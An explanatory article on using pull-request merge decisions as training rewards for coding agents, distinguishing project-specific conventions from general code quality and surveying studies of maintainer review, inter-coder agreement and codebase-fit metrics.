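# Project conventions and general code quality in merge decisions used to train coding agents

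## What a merge label records and what counts as a project convention

Software that many people build together usually lives in a repository, which stores the code and its history. Its maintainers are responsible for the repository and decide which changes go in. Other contributors submit pull requests, which are proposed changes with descriptions, and the maintainers either merge them into the codebase or close them. Coding agents now submit pull requests too. These programs are built on large language models and can read a repository, edit its files and run its tests with little human help.

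Developers of coding agents need a signal of whether an agent's work is good, and pull request histories offer millions of merge decisions by people who know the code. But each decision can mix two kinds of reason. A maintainer may reject a change because it does not work, which would be a reason in any project, or because it breaks a convention specific to that project. Anyone who trains an agent on these decisions, or evaluates an agent trained on them, needs to tell the two apart.

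### From submission to merge or closure

For example, an agent might set out to fix a Python project's export function, which loses the last row of every table. The agent starts from an isolated copy of the code, either a branch inside the repository or a fork, which is a separate copy under the contributor's own account. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, forks are popular in open source because strangers can write to their own forks without permission, while small teams with private code more often share one repository. The agent edits the files, commits the edits (records them as steps in the history) and opens a pull request.

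Automated checks run next; GitHub's *About pull requests* lists tests, builds and code scanning. Many projects add a linter, a tool that flags departures from a set style. A reviewer then reads the changed lines and comments on them, and the contributor responds with more commits until the reviewer is satisfied or one of them gives up. Some repositories enforce this sequence. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* describes branch protection rules that commonly keep the merge button disabled until at least one other collaborator has approved the change and every required check has passed.

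After that, anyone with write access can merge the pull request. A maintainer may instead close it without merging, and GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* gives two typical reasons, that the change is no longer needed or that another branch has a different solution. Neither reason concerns the quality of the code. Maintainers can also revert a change after merging it.

A merge label records whether a pull request was merged or closed without being merged. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) determines this from timestamps. A pull request counts as merged if it has a merge time, as closed unmerged if it has only a closing time, and as open, with no label yet, if it has neither. The study leaves out reverts because they can come from redesign as well as from defects, so a change that is merged and later reverted keeps its merged label.

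### The outcome as a reward of 1 or 0

A reward is a number that a training algorithm assigns to a model's action. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used a family of these algorithms called policy gradient methods to train Tab, its code-completion model. As Cursor describes them, these methods let the model act with some randomness and make the actions that earn high rewards more likely.

Merge labels can drive the same procedure, with a reward of 1 for a merge and 0 for a closure. If the maintainers merge the fix to the export function, the agent receives a 1, and training raises the probability of everything in the patch, including the corrected loop, the name of a new variable, the helper function the agent called, and the entry in the changelog (the project's running list of changes between releases). The reward doesn't distinguish the loop, which would have been right in any project,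 from the changelog entry, whose form was specific to this project.

Research systems often take the reward from tests instead. In *Li²SAO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, the training code applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the repository and gives a reward of 1 only if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests that passed before still do. This reward is less noisy than a merge label but covers less. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) points out that names, formatting and the order of methods have no effect on what a program does. Tests of behaviour therefore cannot detect differences in them. Maintainers notice these things, along with duplicated logic and code in the wrong place, which is the reason to train on merge labels.

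Published accounts of deployed agents describe schemes similar to the 1-or-0 scheme. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had trained its coding agent Codex with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks so that the output would mirror "human style and PR preferences". In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor turns user responses into rewards for its agent model. They report gains on measures including how often the agent's edits persist in the codebase. Others use the merge label as a filter, treating merged changes as worth imitating whichever project merged them. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from 16.4 million pull requests, removed the unmerged ones and much other noise, and trained a model to reproduce about two million merged changes from 45,267 repositories.

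Maintainers can take days to decide whether to merge a pull request, so a trainer who cannot wait may fit a model to past decisions and use its predictions as labels. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) sets up this prediction problem using only information available when the pull request opens, which excludes review comments, check results and later commits.

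With either kind of reward, much of what decides the outcome lies outside the code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 agent pull requests that well-known open-source projects had rejected. Clear failures by the agent, such as broken tests, accounted for 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, because they were duplicates, had gone inactive, or had been replaced by a newer version of the same change. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason, often because someone had closed them without comment. None of these categories clearly covers a change that worked but broke the project's conventions, so the figures don't show how often that happens.

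A reward of 1 can also be misleading. In the same study, 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests needed a reviewer's feedback or commits before they were merged, often to address missing tests, check configuration or the repository's conventions. The agent would then be rewarded for work that a person helped finish. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), attributes of the submitter explained merging better than any other family of features, for both human and agent pull requests.

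Two maintainers would not always make the same decision about a patch. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers to review agents' patches to three Python projects, mixed with 47 human patches that those projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since the issues were old and the usual automated checks were missing, but METR attributes some of it to personal judgement. Maintainers who rejected working code could tick "code quality" on the review form, which covered both verbose code and code that did not conform to the project's standards. The category therefore combined a fault in nearly any project with breaches of standards that may apply to only one.

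### Four levels of project convention

A project convention is a choice that one project expects and another could reasonably make differently. As with driving on the right, several choices would work, and people benefit from agreeing on one. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) applies this ordinary definition of a convention to code and separates laws, which a project states and enforces, from mores, which are unwritten and emerge from practice. A newcomer can learn mores only from precedent, the existing code in the repository that shows how something was done before. Allamanis and colleagues studied names and formatting, but they note that conventions extend to class layout and design patterns. In practice, conventions appear at four levels.

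The most visible project conventions are formatting and naming, such as indentation, line length, and the choice between `parse_header` and `parseHeader`. Python projects differ on these even though the language has a widely used style guide, PEP 8. The networking library Twisted adopted its own coding standard on May 2, 2001, two months before PEP 8 existed, and Glyph (2012), writing as a member of the project, explained that Twisted would not change everything just to match the rest of the Python world.

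A more project-specific convention is which internal function to use when several would do the job. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, gives an example from the repository Arize-ai/phoenix, where an agent had changed the documentation on evaluating tables of data. A reviewer answered that `async_evaluate_dataframe` was the more common pattern and that the text should feature it more than the synchronous version. Both functions existed, and the reviewer was pointing out which one the project prefers people to use.

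Architecture and placement conventions cover where code goes and which parts may depend on which. For example, one project might keep every database query in a single module, while another lets each feature contain its own queries. Either approach can work well for years, but a patch that suits one will look misplaced in the other.

Finally, contribution duties concern the pull request more than the program. pytest, a testing tool for Python, asks contributors to write a changelog entry in a file such as `changelog/2574.bugfix.rst`, named for the issue number and the type of change. For anything beyond a trivial fix, they also add themselves to an authors file, in alphabetical order. The library python-semver asks for a changelog entry too, but according to its *Adding a Changelog Entry*, contributors put it in a directory called `changelog.d`, and only after opening the pull request.

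General quality means the properties that make a change better in nearly any project, and it has examples at the same four levels. A variable called `timeout_seconds` that holds milliseconds will mislead readers whatever the naming style. Ignoring the error a function returns is a fault whichever function the project prefers. Two modules that each need the other to load first are a problem under most architectures. A description that does not match the change wastes a reviewer's time whether or not there is a changelog. The plainest examples of general quality are correct behaviour and the absence of needless code.

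### The transfer test

The working test for an objection is whether it would still hold if the contributor sent the same change to another competent project in the same language that does roughly similar work. If so, the objection concerns general quality; otherwise, it concerns a convention. "Competent" excludes projects that would accept broken code.

An export function with an off-by-one error loops over `range(len(rows) - 1)` and so never reaches the last row. The maintainer objects that a row is missing. Competent maintainers of any other project would object too, because none would choose to lose the last row. The same expression can be right elsewhere, such as in a loop that compares each row with the next, but that would be a change with a different purpose.

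**camelCase in a snake_case project.** A patch adds a function called `parseHeader` to a codebase that writes `parse_header`, and the maintainer asks for a new name. The same comment would make no sense in Twisted, where camelCase method names are the rule, so the objection is local. If the maintainer instead wrote "match the names around it", the comment would apply almost anywhere, since nearly every project wants a new function to look like its neighbours. Python's *PEP 8* ranks consistency within a project above consistency with the guide, and consistency within one module or function above both. An agent that has learned the broader rule can apply it in other projects. OpenAI appears to have aimed at this. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches research preview of Codex AI software engineering agent for developers*, the company's Embiricos says that the team trained the model to read code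 and infer its style.

Suppose a patch needs to retry a failed download, and the agent writes twenty lines to do it because it never opened the module where the project already has `fetch_with_retry`. The rule "use `fetch_with_retry`" applies only to projects that have that function, but the reason for the rule, that duplicated logic has to be fixed in two places, applies almost everywhere.

The general part of this objection is the rule to look for existing code before writing new code, and the local part is the fact that the code exists, what it is called and where it is. The naming case also contained a general rule, but only agreement was at stake there. The project could have chosen camelCase at the start and been no worse off, whereas duplicated logic would make any project worse off.

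Comments that depend on such local knowledge are not rare. Farrag checked 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests in 2,034 repositories and found that 6.5% named an existing item outside the change. The matching method misses many references, so the true share is probably higher. Some of these comments ask for reuse, and others point to a pattern to follow, as in the phoenix example, or to a file that limits where new code can go.

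The transfer test can also classify objections within a single review differently. Allamanis and colleagues describe a class that a Microsoft developer submitted in 2014, which had no functional problems. A colleague objected that the parameter names `res` and `str` weren't informative enough and that one line was too long. The researchers count both as breaches of the team's conventions. Under the transfer test, the line length is a local convention because teams set different limits, but many other teams would also object to uninformative names. People will disagree about some objections like these, and it is better for labellers to record the doubt than to force an answer.

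### How a reward for a local habit misleads

If an agent is trained on rewards from pytest and then works on python-semver, it might add a file in `changelog/` because that helped its pytest pull requests, even though python-semver keeps its entries in `changelog.d`. A reviewer will catch that in seconds. A habit of calling `fetch_with_retry`, which one project rewarded as good reuse, does more harm because the call fails at runtime in a repository without that function. When a trainer pools labels from many projects, opposite habits may partly cancel out, but a habit that most of those projects happen to share can be mistaken for a general rule.

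Throwing out every label that smells of style is no remedy, because the advice to search before writing would go with it.

The extent of the danger depends on what the agent can see. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), a study of coding agents working on existing code, precedent in the repository overrode the agents' shared defaults, and code near the edit had more influence than code further away. This should prevent most naming mistakes, because the agent can see the names in the file. It helps less with a changelog requirement, which neighbouring functions don't show, or a helper in a distant module. Teams can write these down. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) traces much of the revision work on agent pull requests to a gap between what agents produce and what teams expect, more than to functional errors, and recommends a guideline file such as CLAUDE.md, which tells the agent how to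 work in that repository.

Learning local conventions is harmless, even useful, for an agent that only works where they apply. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring ways to tailor Cursor's model to organisations whose coding patterns differ from the norm. It is appropriate for such a model to learn the organisation's style from the reward, and this becomes a fault only when someone uses the same model on other people's code.

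## Sorting reviewers' objections into local and general ones

A merge label records only whether a change was merged, but reviewers often write down their objections. These comments are the most direct evidence of whether a decision rested on general quality or on a project convention. The transfer test is easy enough to apply to a single comment. To sort several hundred so that someone else would get much the same result, a study needs written rules, at least two people to classify the comments, and a measure of how often they agree.

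### Choosing the comments

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 39,122 review comments on coding agents' pull requests, 71.6% of them written by AI reviewers. Of the 11,118 comments by people, 28.4% were instructions to an agent and another 7.1% dealt with automated tooling. That leaves 7,175 comments, or 18% of the total, and some of these consist only of "lgtm" (looks good to me). Classifying the unfiltered comments would therefore mostly mean studying the opinions of other models.

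Farrag's filter, which others could copy, keeps only the comment that opens a thread on a line of code, so a long argument over one variable name counts once. It also drops comments by bots and by the author of the pull request, and sets aside any that address an agent by its handle. The filter misses the general discussion below a pull request, where maintainers often explain why they closed it. Anyone studying rejection reasons should also include the last comment before the closure.

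A few repositories with heavy review can supply most of a random sample, so Farrag capped the human comparison group at 300 comments per repository. No sampling method can recover objections that nobody wrote down. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and Farrag cites a study by Hindi and colleagues in which most rejected agent pull requests closed without an inline comment. A maintainer who sees at a glance that a patch ignores the project's structure may close it without commenting, so a count of comments can miss some of the worst breaches of convention.

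### Labels and worked examples

One comment can hold two objections, so the coder first splits it. Each objection then gets one label:

- *General*: under the transfer test, it would hold in another competent project.
- *Local*: it would not, because that project could reasonably have chosen differently.
- *Mixed*: a general rule applies here only because of a fact or choice particular to this project.
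- *Unclear*: the comment, the change and the surrounding code do not allow a decision.
- *Not an objection to the code*: a question, thanks, a duplicate, a change of priorities.

"Mixed" and "unclear" need to be separate labels. A mixed objection has two parts that the coder can name, while "unclear" means that the coder lacks evidence. If one label covers both, it will include all the difficult cases, and nobody will be able to tell afterwards how many involved conventions.

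Here are six invented comments on an agent's patch to a Python project.

| Comment | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "This crashes when the list is empty." | General | No competent project wants the crash. |
| "This comment just repeats the line below it." | General | Needless text costs readers time anywhere. |
| "Single quotes, please." | Local | Other projects use double quotes and lose nothing by it. |
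| "Don't add `requests` for this, we already depend on `httpx`." | Mixed | Most projects avoid a second library for the same job, but which library they already have varies. |
| "We still support Python 3.9, so no `match` statements." | Mixed | Code should run on every version a project supports, but each project picks its versions. |
| "Not really how we do things here." | Unclear | The reviewer may mean a house style or a design fault. |

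Two coders are most likely to disagree about the Python 3.9 comment. One will call it general, because the `match` statement arrived in Python 3.10 and the code would fail for some users. The other will call it local, because a project that had dropped 3.9 would accept the same line. Both reasons are correct, and the mixed label records both. It helps to write the two parts separately, as "run on all supported versions" and "3.9 is supported", because an agent could apply the first to another project but would have to look up which versions that project supports.

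The coder should check the repository before labelling the last comment "unclear". If forty neighbouring functions return errors as values and the patch raises an exception, the objection is probably local.

Coders can misuse the transfer test by searching for an exception, because almost any objection would be unimportant in some project. For example, a reviewer's "this allocates memory on every call" would be fussy in a script that runs once a year. The transfer test prevents this by considering only projects that do similar work. If the patch is to a game engine, the coder should imagine other game engines.

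Objections based on a language's widely shared conventions are also hard to classify. "PEP 8 calls for snake_case here" would apply in most Python projects, but Twisted uses a different style and works well, so the objection is local by definition. A coder should note that the convention is common. Otherwise, a trainer who later finds that a model has learned it can't tell whether it came from one project or thousands.

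Coders should also not know whether the project merged the change, or whether a person or an agent wrote it. Someone who knows that a pull request was not merged will tend to find its comments more damning. In Farrag's validation, the judges did not know whether a comment came from an agent's pull request or how large the repository was.

### Two coders and a measure of agreement

Two people label the same sample without seeing each other's answers. The share on which they agree overstates how well the rules work, because two people who both use "general" most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

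kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose two coders label 200 objections. The first labels 120 general, 50 local and 30 mixed, and the second labels 130, 40 and 30. They agree on 160, or 80%. Chance agreement is the probability that both would pick the same label if each labelled at random in those proportions. That is 0.60 × 0.65 for general, plus 0.25 × 0.20 for local, plus 0.15 × 0.15 for mixed, or about 0.46. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or roughly 0.63.

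Kappa depends heavily on the number of labels. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) compared a person's labels with a language model's on 571 review comments, using 12 themes. The two agreed on 78.6% of the comments, slightly less than the invented coders above, but kappa was 0.73. With 12 themes, chance alone would have produced agreement on only about a fifth of the comments. We therefore shouldn't expect kappa to be as high in a study with three labels as in studies with a dozen.

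Kappa suits two coders who each give an item one label. For larger teams, Farrag points to Krippendorff's alpha, which researchers have proposed as the standard measure for several coders. Where an item can have several labels, some researchers report only the raw agreement. For example, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* reports that two of its authors independently labelled the purposes of pull requests and agreed on 75.8% of labels. A third author reviewed every conflict and proposed an answer, and all three discussed the cases until they agreed.

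That is a sensible way to settle disputes, provided the study reports the agreement from before the discussion. It should also report which labels the coders confused. If nearly all the disputes are between local and mixed, the count of general objections is still reliable. Some objections will usually be mixed, so the study should report a range. For example, with 25% local and 15% mixed, conventions played a part in 25% to 40% of objections, depending on whether the mixed ones count.

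The sorting rules will need revision along the way. For *Work Practices and Challenges in Pull-Based Development*, Gousios, Zaidman and colleagues coded hundreds of written survey answers. Three of them each coded a different set of 50 answers per question, then merged their codes and applied them to all the answers. Coding the full set added 30% more codes on average, so a pilot of 50 comments will not expose all the awkward cases.

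A language model can extend the labels to thousands of comments, but Haider and Zimmermann warn that it may misread project-specific terms, which are common in local objections. Farrag had three models from different families judge each comment in a sample of 600. Farrag and four software engineers then checked part of the models' labels, some of which Farrag had reversed on purpose to detect checkers who approved labels without reading.

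### Conventions in human code review

The earliest of these counts comes from Microsoft. Allamanis and colleagues picked 169 code reviews at random from across the company's product groups in 2014, aiming for at least 1,000 discussion threads. They read all 1,093 threads and noted whether each gave feedback on coding conventions of any kind, on names, or on formatting. Conventions came up in 18% of threads and 38% of reviews (95% confidence interval 31% to 46%). Names came up in 9% of threads and formatting in 2%, so at least 7% of threads concerned some other convention.

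The 38% figure is not a reliable measure of the share of reviews with a local objection. The researchers counted complaints about uninformative names as convention feedback, which inflates the figure because many of those complaints would hold in any project. Their definition of a convention covers syntax choices that the language's grammar leaves open, so it may leave out objections about where code belongs or which internal function to call. That would lower the figure. Nobody has recoded the threads to find out which effect is larger. The researchers also do not report agreement between coders for this count.

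They also checked 1,000 commit messages from eight popular open-source projects, and only 4% mentioned a change made to follow conventions. This is a lower bound, because messages often leave such changes out. Still, the researchers conclude from the gap between 38% and 4% that teams correct more breaches during review than after the commit. They suppose that programmers fix many others themselves before review begins. A merge label applies to the version that came out of review, so if the author fixed the names on request, the label records only success.

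In April and May 2014, Gousios and colleagues surveyed 749 integrators, the people who review and merge pull requests for a project. They sent invitations to projects that had received at least one pull request in every week of 2013, but 35% of respondents had heard of the survey some other way. Integrators picked their top three reasons for rejecting a pull request from a list. Technical quality was chosen by 85%, failing tests by 55%, and failure to follow project conventions by 48%.

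The last option covered style separately from low quality, so it comes closer to a count of local reasons than most later categories do. It still can't be turned into a share of rejections, because an integrator who turns down one change in fifty over style might well list style third.

In their written answers, integrators took fit to mean more than formatting. One looked at whether the code's style "matches project style", and another wanted a contribution "in keeping with the spirit of the project's other APIs". Conformance was among the top concerns when Gousios and colleagues asked what makes a contribution good. Different integrators used it to mean the project's current style, its rules for using internal functions, or the idioms of the whole language, such as those in PEP 8. Several of their reasons for accepting code were therefore local.

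Some integrators said they would rather discuss a change with its contributor, to keep the project's style, than reject it. Style objections would then be poor predictors of rejection.

### Comments on agents' pull requests

Haider and Zimmermann's data on agents are consistent with that. They sorted 19,007 inline comments on 3,162 agent pull requests into themes, then compared the merged pull requests with those closed unmerged. Styling made up 10.6% of comments on merged pull requests and 8.9% on rejected ones, and documentation made up 13.0% and 10.1%. Testing comments were more common on rejected pull requests, at 6.5% compared with 5.4% on merged ones. Haider and Zimmermann suggest that reviewers put effort into polishing a change once its logic is sound. The differences are small, and they did not correct for comparing many themes at once, but the direction is the opposite of what one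 would expect if style alone caused many rejections.

The study's themes don't match the transfer test's division into local and general objections. Correctness and core logic took 38.5% of comments, restructuring and the removal of redundancy 14%, documentation 11.4%, and styling 10.3%. Styling covers readability, which is mostly general, and consistency, which is mostly local. Documentation includes typos, which any project would want corrected, and changelogs, whose form varies by project. The core logic theme has "pattern", "helper" and "utility" among its keywords, so a comment telling an agent to use the project's own helper could fall under it. Haider and Zimmermann also don't describe removing comments by AI reviewers, which may make up a good part of the 19,007 they analyzed.

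*On the Use of Agentic Coding* looked at what people changed in Claude Code's pull requests before merging them. It counted 45.1% of the merged pull requests as needing revision. Of the revisions, 47.7% fixed bugs, 29.0% updated documentation, 27.1% restructured code and 23.4% improved code style. These shares overlap because one revision could have several purposes. The study's definition of style, which it used to sort pull requests by purpose, covers both readability and consistency. The 23.4% therefore doesn't separate the two, and neither does Haider and Zimmermann's 10.3%.

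*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), whose first two authors hand-coded comments by human reviewers, has a narrower category, "Naming Convention", for requests to rename something to comply with conventions. At least as defined, it excludes complaints that a name is merely vague. The study took its comments only from merged pull requests, so it can show how often reviewers ask for such fixes but not how often a breach leads to rejection. Filtering, which included removing bots and agents, reduced its 9,403 comments to 2,735.

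None of these studies shows that agents break local conventions more than people do. Farrag comes closest, comparing how often reviewers refer to existing code outside the change in agent and human pull requests from the same 1,845 repositories. Reviewers made slightly more of these references on agent pull requests, but the difference was not robust. The two groups are also not cleanly separated, because developers open many agent pull requests under their own accounts and often work in the repository themselves.

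### METR's maintainer study

Comments show what reviewers mentioned. METR came closest to an experiment on what reviewers would accept, using real maintainers and a fixed set of patches.

The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An automated grader marks an agent's patch as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, who covered 95 of the issues. They reviewed the 47 human patches and 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

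METR put each patch into a private copy of the repository from when the issue was open, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub without being told who or what had written it. They either accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any refusal, and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable. METR had removed stray debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which favoured the agents. The usual automated checks could not run on such old code, so the maintainers had no linter or live test results.

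The main analysis counted every patch that failed the grader as one the maintainers would reject. METR checked this with 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch among them for only one issue.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% rate for human patches, so a model with 34% scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models' pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points higher with the grader than with the maintainers (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. In METR's summary, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The order in which maintainers saw patches had no detectable effect on their decisions, so the gap didn't come from maintainers tiring of the same issue.

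The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. These differences may reflect how strict each project is, but pytest and Sphinx each had only one reviewer in the study, so the results can't separate the project's strictness from the reviewer's.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely changed, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now had only code quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

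### Why maintainers refused patches that their projects had merged

The maintainers rejected about 15 of the 47 human patches, yet on average they rated the patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated around 85% of them at 80% or higher. METR concludes that some subjectivity enters when a patch is nearly done and the reviewer decides whether to ask for one more change.

Changed standards would produce the same pattern, because a patch that followed the project's conventions of several years ago would look almost right today and need only a few updates. The missing automated checks may also have lowered the acceptance rate, but maintainers who recognised old patches from the project's history may have raised it.

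METR's design can't separate noise from changed standards, because no two maintainers judged the same patch. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided their patches at random. If both had reviewed every patch, the share they disagreed on would measure differences in personal judgement, and the kappa calculation above would apply unchanged. Reviewing patches of different ages would measure the drift in standards. If today's maintainers accept last year's merges more readily than merges from 2018, the project's expectations have changed.

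Training on more labels averages out noise but not drift, because old labels are biased towards the conventions of their time. To correct for drift, a trainer would have to give recent decisions more weight or tell the model the date of each decision. Until someone runs the two tests, it is safest to interpret the 68% figure as showing that a past merge is weak evidence that the same maintainers would merge the change now.

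The baseline is a rough estimate because it comes from 47 patches. Its standard 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the model would score 50% against the published baseline, 63% against the low end of that interval and 43% against the high end.

### The "code quality" category

METR's form listed three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. The third covered both verbosity and breaches of the repository's standards, so a maintainer who objected to forty needless lines ticked the same box as one whose project required a different docstring format.

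So we can't tell from the study how much of the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions comes from local objections. GPT-5, for example, may have done worse because it wrote more unnecessary code than the Claude models, or because it was worse at picking up each project's conventions. A trainer could address the first fault by penalising unnecessary code in every project. The second calls for an agent that reads more of the repository before it writes, and a penalty for length would do little to fix it.

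The main-reason rule counts a patch with a bug and the wrong naming style only under the bug, so the totals leave out any breach of convention in a broken patch. The lack of a linter makes the totals even less clear, since a maintainer may have complained about formatting problems that a check would normally have caught before review, or may have missed them.

METR collected written feedback with each decision, so two coders could use the five labels above to split the category, at a small fraction of the cost of the reviews. A future study could also split the box on the form in two, one for code that the maintainer would object to in any project and one for code that breaks this project's conventions. Letting maintainers tick both would help with cases they find hard to assign.

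The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR cautions that later models might perform differently. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with code quality and repository standards, since each agent had only one attempt and received no feedback.

Later benchmarks have tried to measure whether code meets such standards. *SWE-Gate* (2026) uses separate tests for requirements that maintainers raised in review beyond making the feature work. Many patches that passed the functional tests failed these. The requirements include compatibility, which most projects would want in some form, and testable requirements are less likely to be about naming or placement. *SWE-Gate* confirms that functional tests miss part of what reviewers ask for, but it does not separate local requirements from general ones.

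Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* comes closer to separating local objections from general ones. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, so it has a commercial interest in the results. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from repositories they maintain and defined what "mergeable" means in each. The benchmark lists scope, style and adherence to codebase standards as separate criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the benchmark, also lists project conventions as a separate item in the grading rubric, alongside correct behaviour, clean builds and style. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

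FrontierCode does not replicate METR's study, because its maintainers decide in advance what to look for, while METR's maintainers read each patch without knowing its source and could object to anything. A rubric is more consistent, but it can only catch the conventions its author remembered to write down, and newcomers to a project most often break the unwritten ones. Scores on the conventions item alone, reported by repository, would still be more informative about the local part of a merge decision than METR's code quality category.

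## Measuring how well a change fits its codebase, and whether fit predicts merging

Codebase fit is how closely a change resembles the code already in the project that receives it. Researchers can calculate it for every pull request, including those that maintainers closed without comment, whereas review comments and grading rubrics cover only what somebody noticed and wrote down. One method trains a statistical model on the project's code and checks how predictable the new code is. Another runs a style checker on the changed files before and after the change. Studies using each method have found that merged changes fit better than rejected ones, but a study of 50,092 pull requests found only a small effect.

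### Cross-entropy

A language model assigns a probability to each token in a text, given the tokens before it. In code, a token is a name, a keyword, an operator or a piece of punctuation. The early studies of fit used n-gram models, which are little more than tables of counts. With n = 4, the model predicts each token from the three before it. If `return self.` occurs 400 times in a project and `parse_header` comes next 50 times, `parse_header` gets a probability of 50/400, or 0.125. A sequence that never occurs would get a probability of zero, so researchers reserve a little probability for unseen sequences, an adjustment called smoothing.

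Cross-entropy turns these probabilities into one number for a whole passage of N tokens:

cross-entropy = −(log2 p1 + log2 p2 + … + log2 pN) / N

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Suppose a contributor writes `return self.parse_header`, and the model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, so the cross-entropy, which is the average, is 1.75 bits per token. This is equivalent to choosing among about 3.4 equally likely tokens each time.

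If the contributor writes `parseHeader` instead, and the model gives that name a probability of 1/1024, the last token contributes 10 bits and the total rises to 14. The cross-entropy doubles to 3.5 bits per token, and higher cross-entropy means worse fit.

One odd name doubled the average because the passage had only four tokens. In a patch of 400 tokens, the same name would add 7 bits to the total and less than 0.02 to the average. The average is useful for comparing thousands of patches, but it can hide a clear breach of convention in any one of them. To find the breach, the researcher has to look at the number of bits for each token.

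To measure fit at submission, the researcher should train the model on the repository as it stood just before the pull request opened. A later copy already contains the merged changes but not the rejected ones, so the merged changes will look more predictable. Fit would then appear to predict merging whatever the maintainers' reasons had been.

### Code is most predictable from its own project

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, tested whether n-gram models learn anything specific to a project. They took ten Java projects, removed the comments, and trained a model on each project to predict every token from the two before it. They measured each model's cross-entropy on the other nine projects. For comparison, they trained on 90% of a project's lines and tested on the remaining 10%, averaging over ten splits. Cross-entropy was always lower on a project's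 own code.

If the models had learned only Java syntax, a model trained on any of the projects would have done about as well. Hindle and colleagues attribute the difference to each project's own vocabulary and patterns of iteration, field access and method calls. Most of the gain came from the nearest few tokens, since cross-entropy fell little beyond sequences of three or four tokens.

Their other experiment makes cross-entropy harder to interpret as a measure of convention. They sorted 593 Ubuntu packages into ten categories, such as mail, graphics and sound, and found much more repetition within categories than across them. Two mail programs will resemble each other because both handle headers and recipients, even if their developers follow different conventions. Some of a change's fit with its codebase therefore comes from shared subject matter.

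A second model, trained on many projects that do similar work, can help separate departures from local convention from more general faults. Suppose `parseHeader` has a probability of 1/1024 under the project's model and 1/64 under the broader one, which is a surprisal of 10 bits and 6 bits. The name is fairly ordinary elsewhere but unusually rare in this project, which suggests a local convention. A misspelling such as `prase_header` would be improbable under both models, which suggests a fault or something new. This is a rough statistical version of the transfer test, and a researcher would have to check it against human labels before relying on it.

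### How Naturalize infers a convention

Allamanis and colleagues built Naturalize, a tool that uses this kind of score to suggest names and formatting. Their example is `res`, a parameter of type `QueryResults` whose name a Microsoft reviewer had criticised as uninformative.

1. Naturalize collects every place in the relevant scope where the name occurs, since a renaming has to change them all together.
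2. It takes the few tokens around each occurrence and searches the rest of the codebase for the same sequence with another name in that position. Elsewhere in the project, `QueryResults` might be followed by `results` or `queryResults`, so these become candidates.
3. It substitutes each candidate into the code and calculates the average log-probability per token, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed. The name `i` is common in code, but it hardly ever follows `QueryResults`, so it gets a poor score.
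4. It compares the candidates with the original and suggests only those that improve the score by a set margin. If the original ranks highest, it suggests nothing.

In the worked example above, changing `parseHeader` to `parse_header` improves the score by 1.75 bits per token, so a margin of 1 would produce a suggestion and a margin of 2 would not.

The margin also prevents Naturalize from making suggestions where a project has no settled habit. In the codebase that Allamanis and colleagues describe, some empty methods have a space between the braces and others have none. The two versions get similar scores, so the difference is smaller than the margin. Users choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the tool sets the margin by trying different values on randomly chosen methods from the existing code, which it treats as conventional.

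A model that rewards resemblance to existing code would replace every distinctive name with a common one unless it handled rare names separately. Naturalize converts names that occur only once in the training code into a single "rare name" token, which can be a candidate. If that token scores best, the unusual name stays. At reasonable margins, the tool proposed a more common name for only about 20% of the names it had never seen.

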